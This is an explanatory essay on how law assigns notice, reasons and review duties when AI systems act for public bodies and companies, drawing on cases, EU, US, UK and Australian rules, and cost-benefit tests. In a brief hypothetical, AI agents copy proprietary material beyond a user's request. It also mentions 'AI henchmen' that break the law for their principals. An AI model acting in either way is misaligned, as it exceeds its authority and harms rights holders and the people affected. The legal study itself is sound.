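# Notice, reasons and review when AI systems act under delegated authority

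## Delegated authority and the duties that come with it

Delegated authority is power to act or decide that one person or body gives to another within stated limits. Governments, companies and individuals now give such power to AI systems, which stop benefit payments, screen job applicants, book travel and negotiate prices. The people affected often did not choose the system. Law and policy therefore attach three duties to these actions: to tell affected people truthfully that an AI system was involved, to give them written reasons for the outcome, and to offer a review that can change it.

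Suppose a state welfare office uses an AI system to check whether people on food assistance still qualify. The system wrongly attributes another woman's wages to a claimant with the same name, and the claimant's next payment does not arrive. The welfare office is the *principal*, because the system acts for it, and also the *deployer*, the organisation that put the system to use. The software company that built the system is the *provider*. The claimant is an *affected person*, and so are her children, who have never used the system and may not know it exists. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Citron described US systems that were already ending food stamps, welfare payments and Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) without human judgment.

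### Delegation by public bodies

The welfare office did not own the power it handed to the software. The legislature gave it that power, for a purpose and with conditions, and an office that passes the work on stays answerable for the result. Where a statute names the person who is to decide, that person normally may not pass the decision on at all. Otherwise, as Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, told an audience of British government lawyers, the named person may shuffle off a responsibility that is properly theirs. (Lord Sales sits on the UK Supreme Court, but this was a lecture and binds nobody.)

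Ministers could not work under that rule if courts applied it literally, because statutes give them far more decisions than one person could make. British courts addressed this in 1943 in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works*. Under the Carltona principle, an official acts as the minister's *alter ego*, and the official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own. Illingworth points out in *Medieval institutions* that, strictly speaking, no delegation has therefore taken place. Someone who delegates must keep enough control for the decision to remain recognisably theirs, but a minister whose official decides does not have to meet that test. A legislature can exclude the principle by requiring the minister to act in person. Administrative Law Matters' *Personal Ministerial Powers, Delegation and Soft Law* discusses one example, the 2023 case of *Davis v Minister for Immigration*, in which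 the High Court of Australia had to decide what part civil servants could play in exercising such a power.

Sales thinks nobody should assume that software can act as a minister's alter ego, or that a statute letting a body delegate to human staff also lets it delegate to software, since the legislators who wrote such statutes seldom had automation in mind. An official who wants to automate must therefore first ask whether the body has power to decide in this way. The question matters most where no person takes part in the individual case, and hardly arises where a person decides with a system's help. Sales also warns that a system that applies one statistical model to everybody may not allow for the unusual case, which anyone with a discretion has to be willing to hear. He would expect a lawful arrangement to include a human who has considered all the relevant data, who has the authority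 and competence to change the outcome, and whose oversight is more than a token. Starting from the question of power is also practical for a court, because a judge who cannot trace how a machine-learning system got from its inputs to its output can still ask whether anyone was entitled to delegate the decision to it.

Sales also expects argument over whether an automated output is a "decision" in the legal sense. A relevant case is the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An officer with authority to grant the waiver spoke to both men, keyed some information into a template for bulk letters, and never read the resulting letter. In the letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by the end of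 January 2015, a figure "inclusive of" estimated interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later called the letter an error and refused to waive more than a very small part of the interest.

All three appeal judges read the letter as Pintarich had, to mean that paying the stated sum would clear the debt. Two still ruled against him because they held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion, and the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, objecting that the majority's approach would let an agency disown what looked like a decision by pointing to what had been in an officer's head. Kerr thought that the expectation of human thought behind every decision was fast becoming "an artefact of the past". Kerr also noted that the bank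 had lent money on the strength of the letter but had no voice in the case. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because, the Tax Institute (2018) reported, it had too little prospect of success.

The scope of *Pintarich* is unclear. The software filled in a template and assessed nothing, and the majority thought such confusion would not arise very often. Applied broadly, though, the mental-process test would mean that a wholly automated refusal is not a decision either. Because the main Australian statute on judicial review centres on decisions, the food-assistance claimant could find that she has nothing to challenge. She could also argue that if nobody decided to stop her payment, she is still entitled to it. The tax office used the test in a similar way.

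A legislature can avoid this problem by providing that a computer's output stands as the agency's decision, as Australia did in 2011 for the registration of business names. *Deliberation and automation*, a scholarly response to the case, argues that courts should read the word "decision" flexibly. In *Yorston v Attorney General* (2026), which concerned errors in an automated report of criminal convictions, New Zealand's Court of Appeal rejected the argument that a court could not review the errors because a machine had made them. According to the law firm Simpson Grierson's *Automation under review*, the court viewed retrieving the reports as an exercise of executive power like any other. The Australian Government's *Accountability* guidance takes a similar but milder position, saying that agencies "should consider" mechanisms that keep the agency or the official responsible, including a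 power to override the AI system.

### Delegation between private parties

In private law, the main concern is the outsider who deals with someone else's agent. An agent who acts within the authority its principal has given binds the principal, so a hotel that takes a booking from a company's travel manager can bill the company. Any further rights the hotel has depend on what it knew. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US common law, sets out the rules for contracts in sections 6.01 to 6.03.

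If the hotel knows that the travel manager acts for a principal and knows who the principal is, the principal is *disclosed*. The contract is then between the hotel and the company, and the travel manager is not a party unless they have agreed otherwise. If the hotel knows that there is a principal but not who it is, the travel manager normally becomes a party as well. If the hotel does not know that the travel manager acts for anyone, the principal is *undisclosed*. The manager is then a party, and so is the company unless the contract excludes it.

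These rules give the outsider a fallback, since an agent who conceals the principal is normally personally liable for the bargain. If the travel manager is replaced by an *AI agent*, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks through a series of actions with little step-by-step instruction, the hotel loses that fallback because software cannot owe a bill. The hotel can pursue only the principal, whose name it may not know. Disclosing the principal therefore matters more to an outsider when the agent is software than when it is a person. But even a hotel that knows exactly which company it is dealing with may not know that the agent is software and that nobody at the company read its last message.

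The word "agent" is used loosely here. Section 1.01 of the Restatement requires an agent to consent to act for the principal, and it is doubtful that software can consent. Contract rules also don't help the food-assistance claimant, who made no contract.

### Why the duties stay with people and organisations

An AI system has no legal personality. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes it under current US law as property that holds no rights, bears no duties and cannot be sued. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 denied AI systems personhood by statute. Any duty to give the claimant an explanation must therefore fall on a person or an organisation.

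Mukherjee and Chang worry that in practice no one may be held responsible for what an AI system does. They imagine a user who asks a system for a report on market trends, and the system launches subordinate AI agents that copy proprietary and copyrighted material on a large scale. The agents cannot be sued, the user gave only a general and lawful instruction, and the developer can argue that it sells a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat what the system was directed towards, what it could predict and what safeguards it had as evidence of the intent, foresight and care of the developers, deployers and users behind it.

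The gap they describe is real, but it is a gap in fault-based liability. A statute can require the deployer to notify, give reasons or review regardless of fault, so the claimant does not have to prove what anyone at the welfare office intended or foresaw.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), would go further and impose legal duties on AI agents directly. They want the law to treat an AI agent as a "legal actor", attributing actions to it and holding it to duties without giving it any rights. Rights and duties are already separable, they observe, since young children have rights but few duties. They treat software differently from other tools because it can take in a legal rule and change its behaviour accordingly. If a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

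"Law-Following AI" proposes that developers build AI agents that serve their principals loyally but refuse illegal orders. It contrasts these with "AI henchmen", agents that break the law whenever doing so helps the principal and looks safe. The paper presents the case as strongest inside government, where immunity rules often shield officials and the state from later lawsuits, and where AI agents replace human staff who might have balked at an unlawful order. Under this proposal, if a welfare office told an agent to stop payments without the notice the law requires, the agent would refuse.

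One objection is that many legal duties depend on intent or knowledge, which software may not have. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts already infer human intent from outward signs and could adopt working rules for software, such as treating an AI system as knowing whatever information it has been given while running. They also deny that blaming the machine frees its owners of responsibility, because developers and principals would have to ensure that their agents follow the law.

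That reply seems right, and it also shows how modest the proposal is in practice. Software has no money to pay a fine, so a duty "on" an AI agent works as a standard for its design, enforced against people through liability or through a test that the deployer must pass before using the agent in a sensitive role. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure which laws the standard should cover. The standard might make wrongful stoppages rarer, but it would not give the claimant anyone new to complain to.

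### What notice, reasons and review are for

People need notice to know that there is something to question, reasons to know what to question, and review to have mistakes corrected. For example, an AI system at a benefits office might stop a claimant's payment because it has counted another woman's wages as hers. Without notice, she may think the bank made an error. If she learns that the office stopped the payment but not why, she cannot know that the wages are the problem. Her payslips can help her only if someone has the power to restore the payment.

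In American law, the duties of notice, reasons and review owe much to the US Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City already gave welfare recipients some protection before ending their payments. A caseworker had to discuss any doubts with the recipient, who then received a letter giving reasons and had seven days to request review by a more senior official and submit a written statement. A full hearing was available only after the payments stopped, and recipients who won received the money withheld. The Court held that recipients were entitled to a hearing before payments stopped. They must get timely notice detailing the reasons, a chance to speak and to confront witnesses against them, and an impartial decision-maker who states the reasons for the outcome and the evidence behind it.

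The deciding factor was the position of an eligible person whose payments stop by mistake. That person may have nothing to live on during the dispute, and having to find food and rent each day makes it harder to challenge the welfare office. Back pay does not remedy that. But the Court was weighing competing interests, and it accepted that officials may end some other public benefits before holding a hearing. English law is even more restrained about requiring reasons. Sales notes that public bodies there have no general duty to give them, although statute or fairness may require them in a particular case. Each legal system therefore sets thresholds for when these duties apply.

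Citron showed how automation can make these protections ineffective even while they remain in law. Some systems gave no notice. The benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no audit trail, so nobody could reconstruct which facts and rules produced an outcome. Hearing officers tended to presume that the computer was right. Programmers also changed the rules when they turned them into code, and so made policy without delegated authority to do it.

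She also found a flaw in the test that US courts apply when someone asks for more procedure. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), they have weighed the benefit of the extra step against its cost. Suppose an expert would charge $40,000 to find out how the matching rule went wrong. A court that looks at one claimant at a time will find that no single claimant's food assistance justifies the expense, even if the same rule has cut off 2,000 households and the cost comes to $20 each.

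### Administrative law as a model for controlling AI delegates

An official who oversees an AI system often cannot check an answer by redoing the work. Legislatures and courts have long had the same problem with expert agencies, which know more than their overseers and may drift from the aims they were meant to serve. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that the tools legislatures and courts developed for agencies can also be applied to AI systems. A court that cannot tell whether a pollution limit is correct can still check that the agency considered all the evidence in the record and gave its true reasons rather than a justification written afterwards. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must be explicit when it delegates a question of major importance.

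Caputo, writing about using AI systems to help govern AI, would keep some matters, such as thresholds for critical risks, under close human direction. An AI system might do the research for such a threshold while an accountable person accepts or rejects it. The same reasoning applies at least as well to more ordinary cases. A hearing officer can see from the record that the wages came from an employer the claimant never worked for, without understanding the matching model.

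Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and grants that administrative law fits many problems of AI governance badly. The demand for reasons is one weak point, because an AI system can easily produce a plausible justification that may not name what actually drove the outcome. Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting AI systems could eventually give more assurance on this than anyone has ever had about human officials. For now, Sales's caution looks sounder. Sales advises judges to be especially careful with explanations offered after the event when the responsible official cannot say why the system did what it did.

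The administrative burden of these duties is a further difficulty. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, concedes that records and reasons made expert government reviewable partly by replacing checks on substance with checks on procedure, and that the procedures then piled up. A recent revision of the US standard for fine particles in the air took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble to change one number. An office that produces paperwork on that scale for every automated decision will lose whatever it gained by automating.

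Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, reject the emphasis on procedure altogether. They argue that algorithmic power gets its legitimacy from the people subject to it, who must authorise it through their representative institutions, and that safeguards that begin to work only after the harm come too late. This criticism is fair when an office had no power to install a system, however good the appeals it offers. But appeals are still needed when a system is properly authorised, because it can still confuse two people with the same name.

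Procedural duties also do not limit how much harm a delegate may do to people. An office could announce its use of AI, accurately explain each decision to stop a payment, and review those decisions on request, yet still stop payments it had no need to stop. Bans on *gratuitous harm* address this problem. Harm is gratuitous when no legitimate purpose of the delegated authority requires it, either because it serves no such purpose or because a less harmful means would have served that purpose equally well.

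## Which AI actions trigger the duties

An AI system at a welfare office might sort the post, send reminders, compare wage records and stop a payment. None of the laws discussed here requires notice, reasons and review for all of these actions. Each sets a threshold based on how much the system contributed to the outcome, how seriously the outcome affects someone and, in several of the laws, the sector.

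Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone. The United Kingdom rewrote its version of that rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and South Korea has a similar rule in Article 37-2 of its Personal Information Protection Act. The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act depends on a list of high-risk uses. Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 (2026) covers decisions that software "materially influences". California has privacy regulations on automated decisions and a bill, SB 947, on discipline and dismissal. Australian Privacy Principle 1.7 concerns what organisations publish in their privacy policies.

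| Law | Trigger | Sectors | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | All, with separate rules for policing | 25 May 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects and no meaningful human involvement | All, with separate rules for policing | February 2026 |
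| South Korea, Article 37-2 | A decision by a completely automated system | Most, but not automated administrative acts | 15 March 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful | Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, credit and public benefits | 2 August 2026 on paper, but probably later in practice |
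| Colorado SB 26-189 | Software output that materially influences a consequential decision | Education, work, housing, finance, insurance, health care, essential government services | 1 January 2027 |
| California privacy regulations | Technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in a significant decision | Finance, housing, education, work, health care | 1 January 2027 for automated decisions |
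| California SB 947 | An employer's reliance on an automated system to discipline or dismiss | Work | Bill introduced in 2026 |
| Australian Privacy Principle 1.7 | A program that makes, or substantially and directly contributes to, a decision likely to affect someone significantly | Agencies and organisations under the Privacy Act | 10 December 2026 |

The laws also differ in which duties an action triggers. Principle 1.7 requires an organisation to describe its automated decisions in its privacy policy, so a claimant learns nothing from it about her own case. Article 86 gives her an explanation but no review. In South Korea a person may ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision, but may refuse the decision only if it significantly affects their rights or duties. Colorado requires notice before the software is used, but requires a fuller account and a chance of review only after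 an adverse outcome.

### Decisions that software makes alone

In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the leading ruling on Article 22 of the GDPR, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the German credit agency SCHUFA. The Court held that Article 22 applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Article 22 then prohibits the decision, whether or not the person invokes the prohibition, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Where an exception applies, safeguards must accompany the decision, normally including a right to human intervention and a right to contest the outcome.

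The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. The agency gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the decisions.

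If the Court had accepted this division of labour, SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score, would not have owed OQ an account of an automated decision. The bank might have owed her one but generally would not have had the information. To avoid this gap, the Court held that calculating the score was itself a decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court said a narrower reading would create a risk of circumvention.

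After SCHUFA, it is harder for two organisations to avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between them. If a welfare office nearly always stops a payment when a contractor's system gives a claimant a high risk score, the contractor may be making an automated decision. But the Court did not say what percentage of decisions must follow a score to draw "strongly" on it. A bank that refuses 95% of applicants with low scores is presumably covered, while one that refuses 60% could argue that its staff decide.

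### Adding a nominal human step

The word "solely" gives deployers an obvious way to avoid the duties. According to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), many scholars doubt that the GDPR can deliver an effective right to explanation, partly because so many automated decisions fall outside its rules.

Suppose the welfare office has a caseworker approve each stopped payment. The system sends her 300 recommendations a day, which leaves 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift, and she approves all of them. A human now formally makes every decision, but little has changed in substance, except that the office can argue that Article 22 no longer applies.

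Under guidance that European data protection regulators adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the rule on solely automated decisions by fabricating human involvement. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal similarly found that human involvement in Uber's automated deactivation of drivers was little more than symbolic. It is hard for a claimant to prove that human involvement was only symbolic. If she receives a letter with a caseworker's name on it, she has no way of knowing that the caseworker spent a minute and a half on her file or has never disagreed with the system.

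Newer laws state the test for human involvement explicitly. Under the UK reform, the test is whether human involvement was meaningful, and organisations must consider how far they reached the decision by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The reform also relaxed the law so that organisations may generally make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards. The stricter prohibition now applies mainly to sensitive data such as health records. Under California's privacy regulations, human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision.

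Even a genuine human role can reduce a person's rights. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the older Colorado Privacy Act lets people opt out of profiling for certain important decisions. Companies must honour the request if the processing is "solely automated" or "human reviewed", but they may refuse it if the processing is "human involved", as long as they provide certain information about the decision. That distinction makes sense if the involvement is real, but it also gives companies a reason to describe a reviewer as a participant.

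### Colorado's test of material influence

Colorado's new law largely avoids the problem of the nominal human because its test is whether an output materially influences a decision, not whether software acted alone. An output meets the test if it is both more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending. The 300 approvals would easily qualify. A decision that the caseworker considered carefully for an hour might also qualify, if the system's recommendation was the deciding factor.

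California's rules on automated decisions do not cover a lender whose loan officer understands the credit score, reads the rest of the file and has full authority to disagree, because the technology has not replaced human judgment. Colorado's rules cover a lender with the same process if the score affected the result.

A broad trigger makes the exclusions more important, however, and the Colorado General Assembly wrote many. The law excludes routine scheduling, customer-service triage, advertising and content moderation. It also excludes tools that only summarise, organise or present information for human review, provided they produce no inference that materially influences the outcome. But a summary can determine the outcome even if it recommends nothing. If a system condenses a claimant's 40-page file into one page and omits her payslips, a conscientious caseworker may stop her payment,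 and the office can still say that the tool only summarises.

The exclusion for fraud prevention, which also covers identity verification, is more worrying for the food-assistance claimant who lost her payment because of wages earned by someone with the same name. An office that calls its wage matching a fraud check could argue that the law does not apply, although such mismatches are a common reason for wanting a review. There is also some doubt about whether a state office owes the duties at all. The law lists public benefits among its sectors but defines a deployer as a "person doing business in Colorado", which fits a private contractor better than a state office.

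### How Colorado replaced its 2024 act

Colorado's current law replaced Senate Bill 24-205, a more ambitious statute that passed in 2024 but never took effect. The earlier statute was the first comprehensive state law on AI in the United States. It aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination and required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to manage risks, carry out impact assessments and inform people. Governor Jared Polis signed it but, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, warned of a "complex compliance regime" and later formed a working group to revise it.

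The act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026. The AI company x.AI then challenged it in federal court, and the state's attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that on 27 April 2026 the court issued a temporary order blocking it. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, before the original act could take effect.

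The new law dropped the risk-management programmes and impact assessments but kept notice, correction of data and human review. *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), a summary for the state legislature, presents these consumer protections as the core of the law. Affected people therefore kept most of the protections they could use after a bad outcome but lost rules meant to prevent some bad outcomes. The court's order also covered any replacement passed in the same session, and Davis Wright Tremaine cautioned in May that a further motion by x.AI could delay the law's start beyond 1 January 2027.

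California's SB 947 is much narrower, concentrating on discipline and dismissal. It followed Governor Gavin Newsom's 2025 veto of SB 7, a broader bill on automated systems at work. A law this narrow spares employers from arguing about whether a shift-scheduling tool is covered. It also does not cover the steady loss of shifts that may push a worker out without any dismissal.

### The AI Act's timetable and Article 86

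Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so adding a caseworker does not remove the right to an explanation. The system must be listed in Annex III of the Act, and critical infrastructure systems are excluded. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

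CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft promoted, explains that a system may be exempt from high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk and either performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. Sorting job applications before a recruiter reads them can qualify. Sorting may decide which applications the recruiter reads carefully, so the exemption could cover systems with considerable influence. The Act limits the exemption by treating any Annex III system that profiles people as high-risk. Providers must still document and register their use of the exemption, but since the 2026 amendment they no longer have to publish their reasoning.

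That amendment is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk rules would have begun to apply. The EU said it postponed those rules mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. The rules will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

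The amendment's effect on Article 86 is less obvious. The amendment postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment does not change its wording or date. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the general rule that provisions not postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026. On a straightforward reading, people in the EU therefore already have the right.

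Two other provisions make that reading doubtful. The right depends on the system being "high-risk", but the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, Article 6(2), is among the postponed provisions. A deployer could argue that no system legally has that status until December 2027. Also, under the amended Article 111(2), "this Regulation" applies to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the postponed date only if those systems later undergo significant design changes. All Annex III systems in use today entered service before that date.

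CMS read this exemption as covering only the obligations in the postponed sections, which would leave Article 86 unaffected. That would be a sensible policy, but the exemption's wording, "this Regulation", is broader than "Chapter III". Article 86 probably applies formally now but is likely to be hard to enforce before December 2027. Even after that, it may not apply to a private deployer with an old, unchanged system. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of August 2030, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). A welfare claimant in the EU could therefore wait four years longer than the Act's general start date suggests, though the GDPR may help her in the meantime.

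### AI agents and the missing decision

Nearly all these thresholds depend on a person or system making a decision, but an AI agent may produce the same result through a series of minor steps. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and argue for controls at the moment an agent acts. The distinction is useful here because an agent can execute many steps without anyone being able to identify the decision behind them.

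Suppose an AI agent at the welfare office asks a claimant for another payslip, sets a short deadline, sends the reminder to an old address and marks her file incomplete. A long-standing rule, possibly older than the agent, then closes the file and ends her payments. Nobody has decided that she is ineligible, and each of the agent's steps looks like scheduling or administrative routing. Her position would be even worse if an Australian court applied the mental-process test from *Pintarich*.

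Small steps can add up to a large effect. If each of twelve steps cuts a claimant's chance of keeping her payments by 5%, her chance falls to 0.95¹², or about 54%, of what it was. Under a law that applies to each step separately, all twelve could count as insignificant.

A court could use either the GDPR or Colorado's law to treat the whole sequence as one decision. The GDPR's explanatory text allows a "decision" to include a measure, and the CJEU read the term broadly. Colorado's definition covers a "decision, determination, or action" and excludes routine tasks only if they do not materially influence eligibility. Someone would still have to establish which steps belong to the sequence, and the claimant, who has received no refusal, may not know there is anything to investigate. It would be simpler for legislators to attach the duties to the loss of the benefit, however many steps led to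 it.

### A duty for every action or only for significant ones

Attaching the duties to every AI action would end disputes over which actions trigger them. Deployers could not avoid the duties by adding a caseworker, renaming a fraud check or splitting a refusal into many small steps. Affected people would not have to prove that an action was significant before getting the information they need to prove it.

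The law already requires notice for some AI systems, whatever their risk class. Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must ensure that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). This covers even a chatbot that gives opening hours. The rule works because adding a line of text takes almost no effort, but it does not cover people whose files a system processes without contacting them.

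Reasons and review take much more work. If an agent takes 5,000 actions a day and a person spends two minutes reviewing each, review requires about 167 hours a day, or 21 full-time staff, most of whom would be checking reminders and file labels. They would soon approve everything, so human review would again be nominal, but on a larger scale. A claimant could also miss the notice that her payment has stopped among thousands about trivial actions.

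Notice therefore needs a low threshold, and individual reasons and review need a higher one. Small actions should still be recorded, because a reviewer may need to reconstruct them later. Where to set the higher threshold depends largely on how burdensome a safeguard is and how much harm it prevents.

### The balance in Mathews v. Eldridge

The American test for weighing cost against harm comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge received disability benefits until the government concluded from his questionnaire answers and medical reports that his disability had ended. It told him why and let him respond in writing, but offered a hearing only after the payments had stopped. The US Supreme Court held that this was enough. It distinguished *Goldberg v. Kelly* because disability benefits do not depend on financial need and written medical evidence usually settles such cases.

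The Court weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the likely value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost. It gave no equation, but the core of the test can be written as one. A safeguard is worth adding if:

**cases × fall in error rate × loss per error > cost of the safeguard**

Suppose a welfare office stops 10,000 payments a year and 8% of the stoppages are wrong. Holding a hearing before each stoppage would reduce the error rate to 3% and cost €30 per case, so the office would spend €300,000 to prevent 500 errors. The hearings are worth holding if each error costs the claimant more than €600. At €900 per error, they would save claimants €450,000 and the office should hold them. At €500, they would save only €250,000, which is less than they cost.

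The number of cases does not change that break-even point, because both the gain and the cost rise with each case. The number matters only for a safeguard with a fixed cost, such as Citron's expert examination of a faulty matching rule.

A safeguard that costs too much to provide to everyone may still be worth providing on request. Suppose only 2,000 of the 10,000 people ask for a hearing, and hearings for them prevent 400 of the 500 errors. The cost falls to €60,000. Even at €500 per error, the gain is €200,000, so the hearings are worth holding. This result depends on people knowing that they can ask and having some idea of what went wrong, so cheap notice and reasons can make an expensive review worthwhile.

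The result depends on estimates that the office usually supplies. If hearings reduce errors by three percentage points instead of five, the gain at €900 per error falls to €270,000 and the safeguard fails the test. In *Mathews*, the parties' figures for how often officials' decisions were reversed ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which cases they counted. The loss per error is just as uncertain. An office might count €500 in missed payments and leave out the overdraft charges and late rent that bring the total to €900. Justice Brennan's dissent in *Mathews* recorded that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture and were sleeping in one bed.

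The sum counts every euro equally, although €500 means more to a family on food assistance than to the office. It also assigns no value to hearing the 9,200 people whose payments the office stopped correctly. They too may want to know why, and to respond, before losing money they live on. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw criticised *Mathews* on similar grounds in 1976, arguing that the Court had focused on accuracy and cost and neglected dignity and equality.

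Respect for the person is a reason to set a minimum that applies whatever the formula's result, though it does not require a €30 hearing in every case. When a payment is stopped, that minimum should include at least a truthful notice, a reason and someone to contact. The formula can then help an office choose between a phone call, a written appeal and a full hearing.

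## Telling people truthfully that an AI system is acting

Suppose the food-assistance claimant phones the welfare office about her missing payment. She may not know that she is talking to an AI system, or whether it acts for the office or for a debt collector. She also may not know that a different AI system helped to stop her payment. If the office later finds that this second system mixed up hundreds of people's wages, she may never hear about it. Notice can cover each of these facts, but the law makes different people responsible for disclosing them and sets different deadlines.

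### Dealing with an AI system

The phone call falls under Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to let people know that they are dealing with AI. The law firm Covington explained, when the guidelines on Article 50 were still in draft, that the information must be clear and distinguishable and must reach people by the first interaction. A spoken sentence at the start of the call would meet this requirement. A line in the office's terms and conditions probably would not, since the claimant would have to find it before she dialled.

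AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists four conditions for the duty. The product must be an AI system, its provider must intend it to interact with people, the communication must be direct, and the other party must be a person. The duty therefore does not cover the wage-matching software, which contacts nobody.

The duty has two exceptions, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. One is for systems used to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The other is for cases where the AI would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" user. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports that the final guidelines treat coding assistants and AI built into home appliances as obvious, but not AI-powered companion pets. A convincing synthetic voice on a welfare helpline surely isn't obvious either.

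Other parts of Article 50 cover people who encounter AI without conversing with it. A shop that uses cameras to read customers' emotions must tell them it is doing so. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that it is artificial, with some exceptions.

### For whom the AI system acts

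Article 50(1) does not mention the principal, but the guidelines that the Commission approved on 20 July 2026 do (European Commission, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). Under them, an AI agent that makes bookings, handles correspondence, negotiates or buys things must disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports. A provider that cannot tell in advance whether its agent will interact with people should build it to disclose itself wherever it might do so. Greenberg Traurig noted that, under the draft, the duty covers third parties the agent encounters as well as the person who instructed it. A hotel clerk who answers an AI agent's call should therefore learn which company wants the room.

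This goes further than the law on human agents, which allows undisclosed principals. The stricter rule is reasonable, since nobody can enforce a contract against software, but its legal basis is weak. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and a provider could argue that the Commission has added a requirement that the legislators left out. Providers also seldom know who will use their agents or for what, so they can only build in a field for the principal's name. They then depend on the principal to fill it in truthfully, but Article 50(1) puts no duty on principals.

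### Use of an AI system in a decision

Most notice rules concern decisions, and here the duty usually falls on the deployer.

| Rule | Who tells whom | When | Content and form |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(7) | Employers tell workers and their representatives | Before using a high-risk system at work | That the system will be used on them |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Deployers tell people about whom a listed high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions | Not stated | That they are subject to the system; no set form |
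| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | The organisation in charge of the data tells the person | On collecting data from the person, or normally within a month if the data comes from elsewhere | That it makes solely automated decisions, the logic involved and the likely consequences, in plain language |
| Colorado, pre-use notice | Deployers tell consumers | Before use | That the technology is in use and how to learn more; a prominent public notice is enough |
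| Colorado, adverse-outcome notice | Deployers tell the consumer | Within 30 days of the outcome | The decision, the system's role and the person's rights |
| California, pre-use notice | Businesses tell consumers | At or before collection of the data | The specific purpose, how the system works, and the rights to opt out and to get information; prominent display |

Article 26(11) is short. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires employers to tell workers "before" using a system but sets no such time for telling anyone else. Recital 93, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the notice should include the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the person's right to an explanation, in the wording that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding, so a deployer that sends a one-sentence notice without these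 details has arguably complied.

The difficulty under the GDPR is that notice can come too early to be useful. A claimant might receive a notice about automated decisions with her benefits application form in January 2025, then lose her payments 33 months later, in October 2027.

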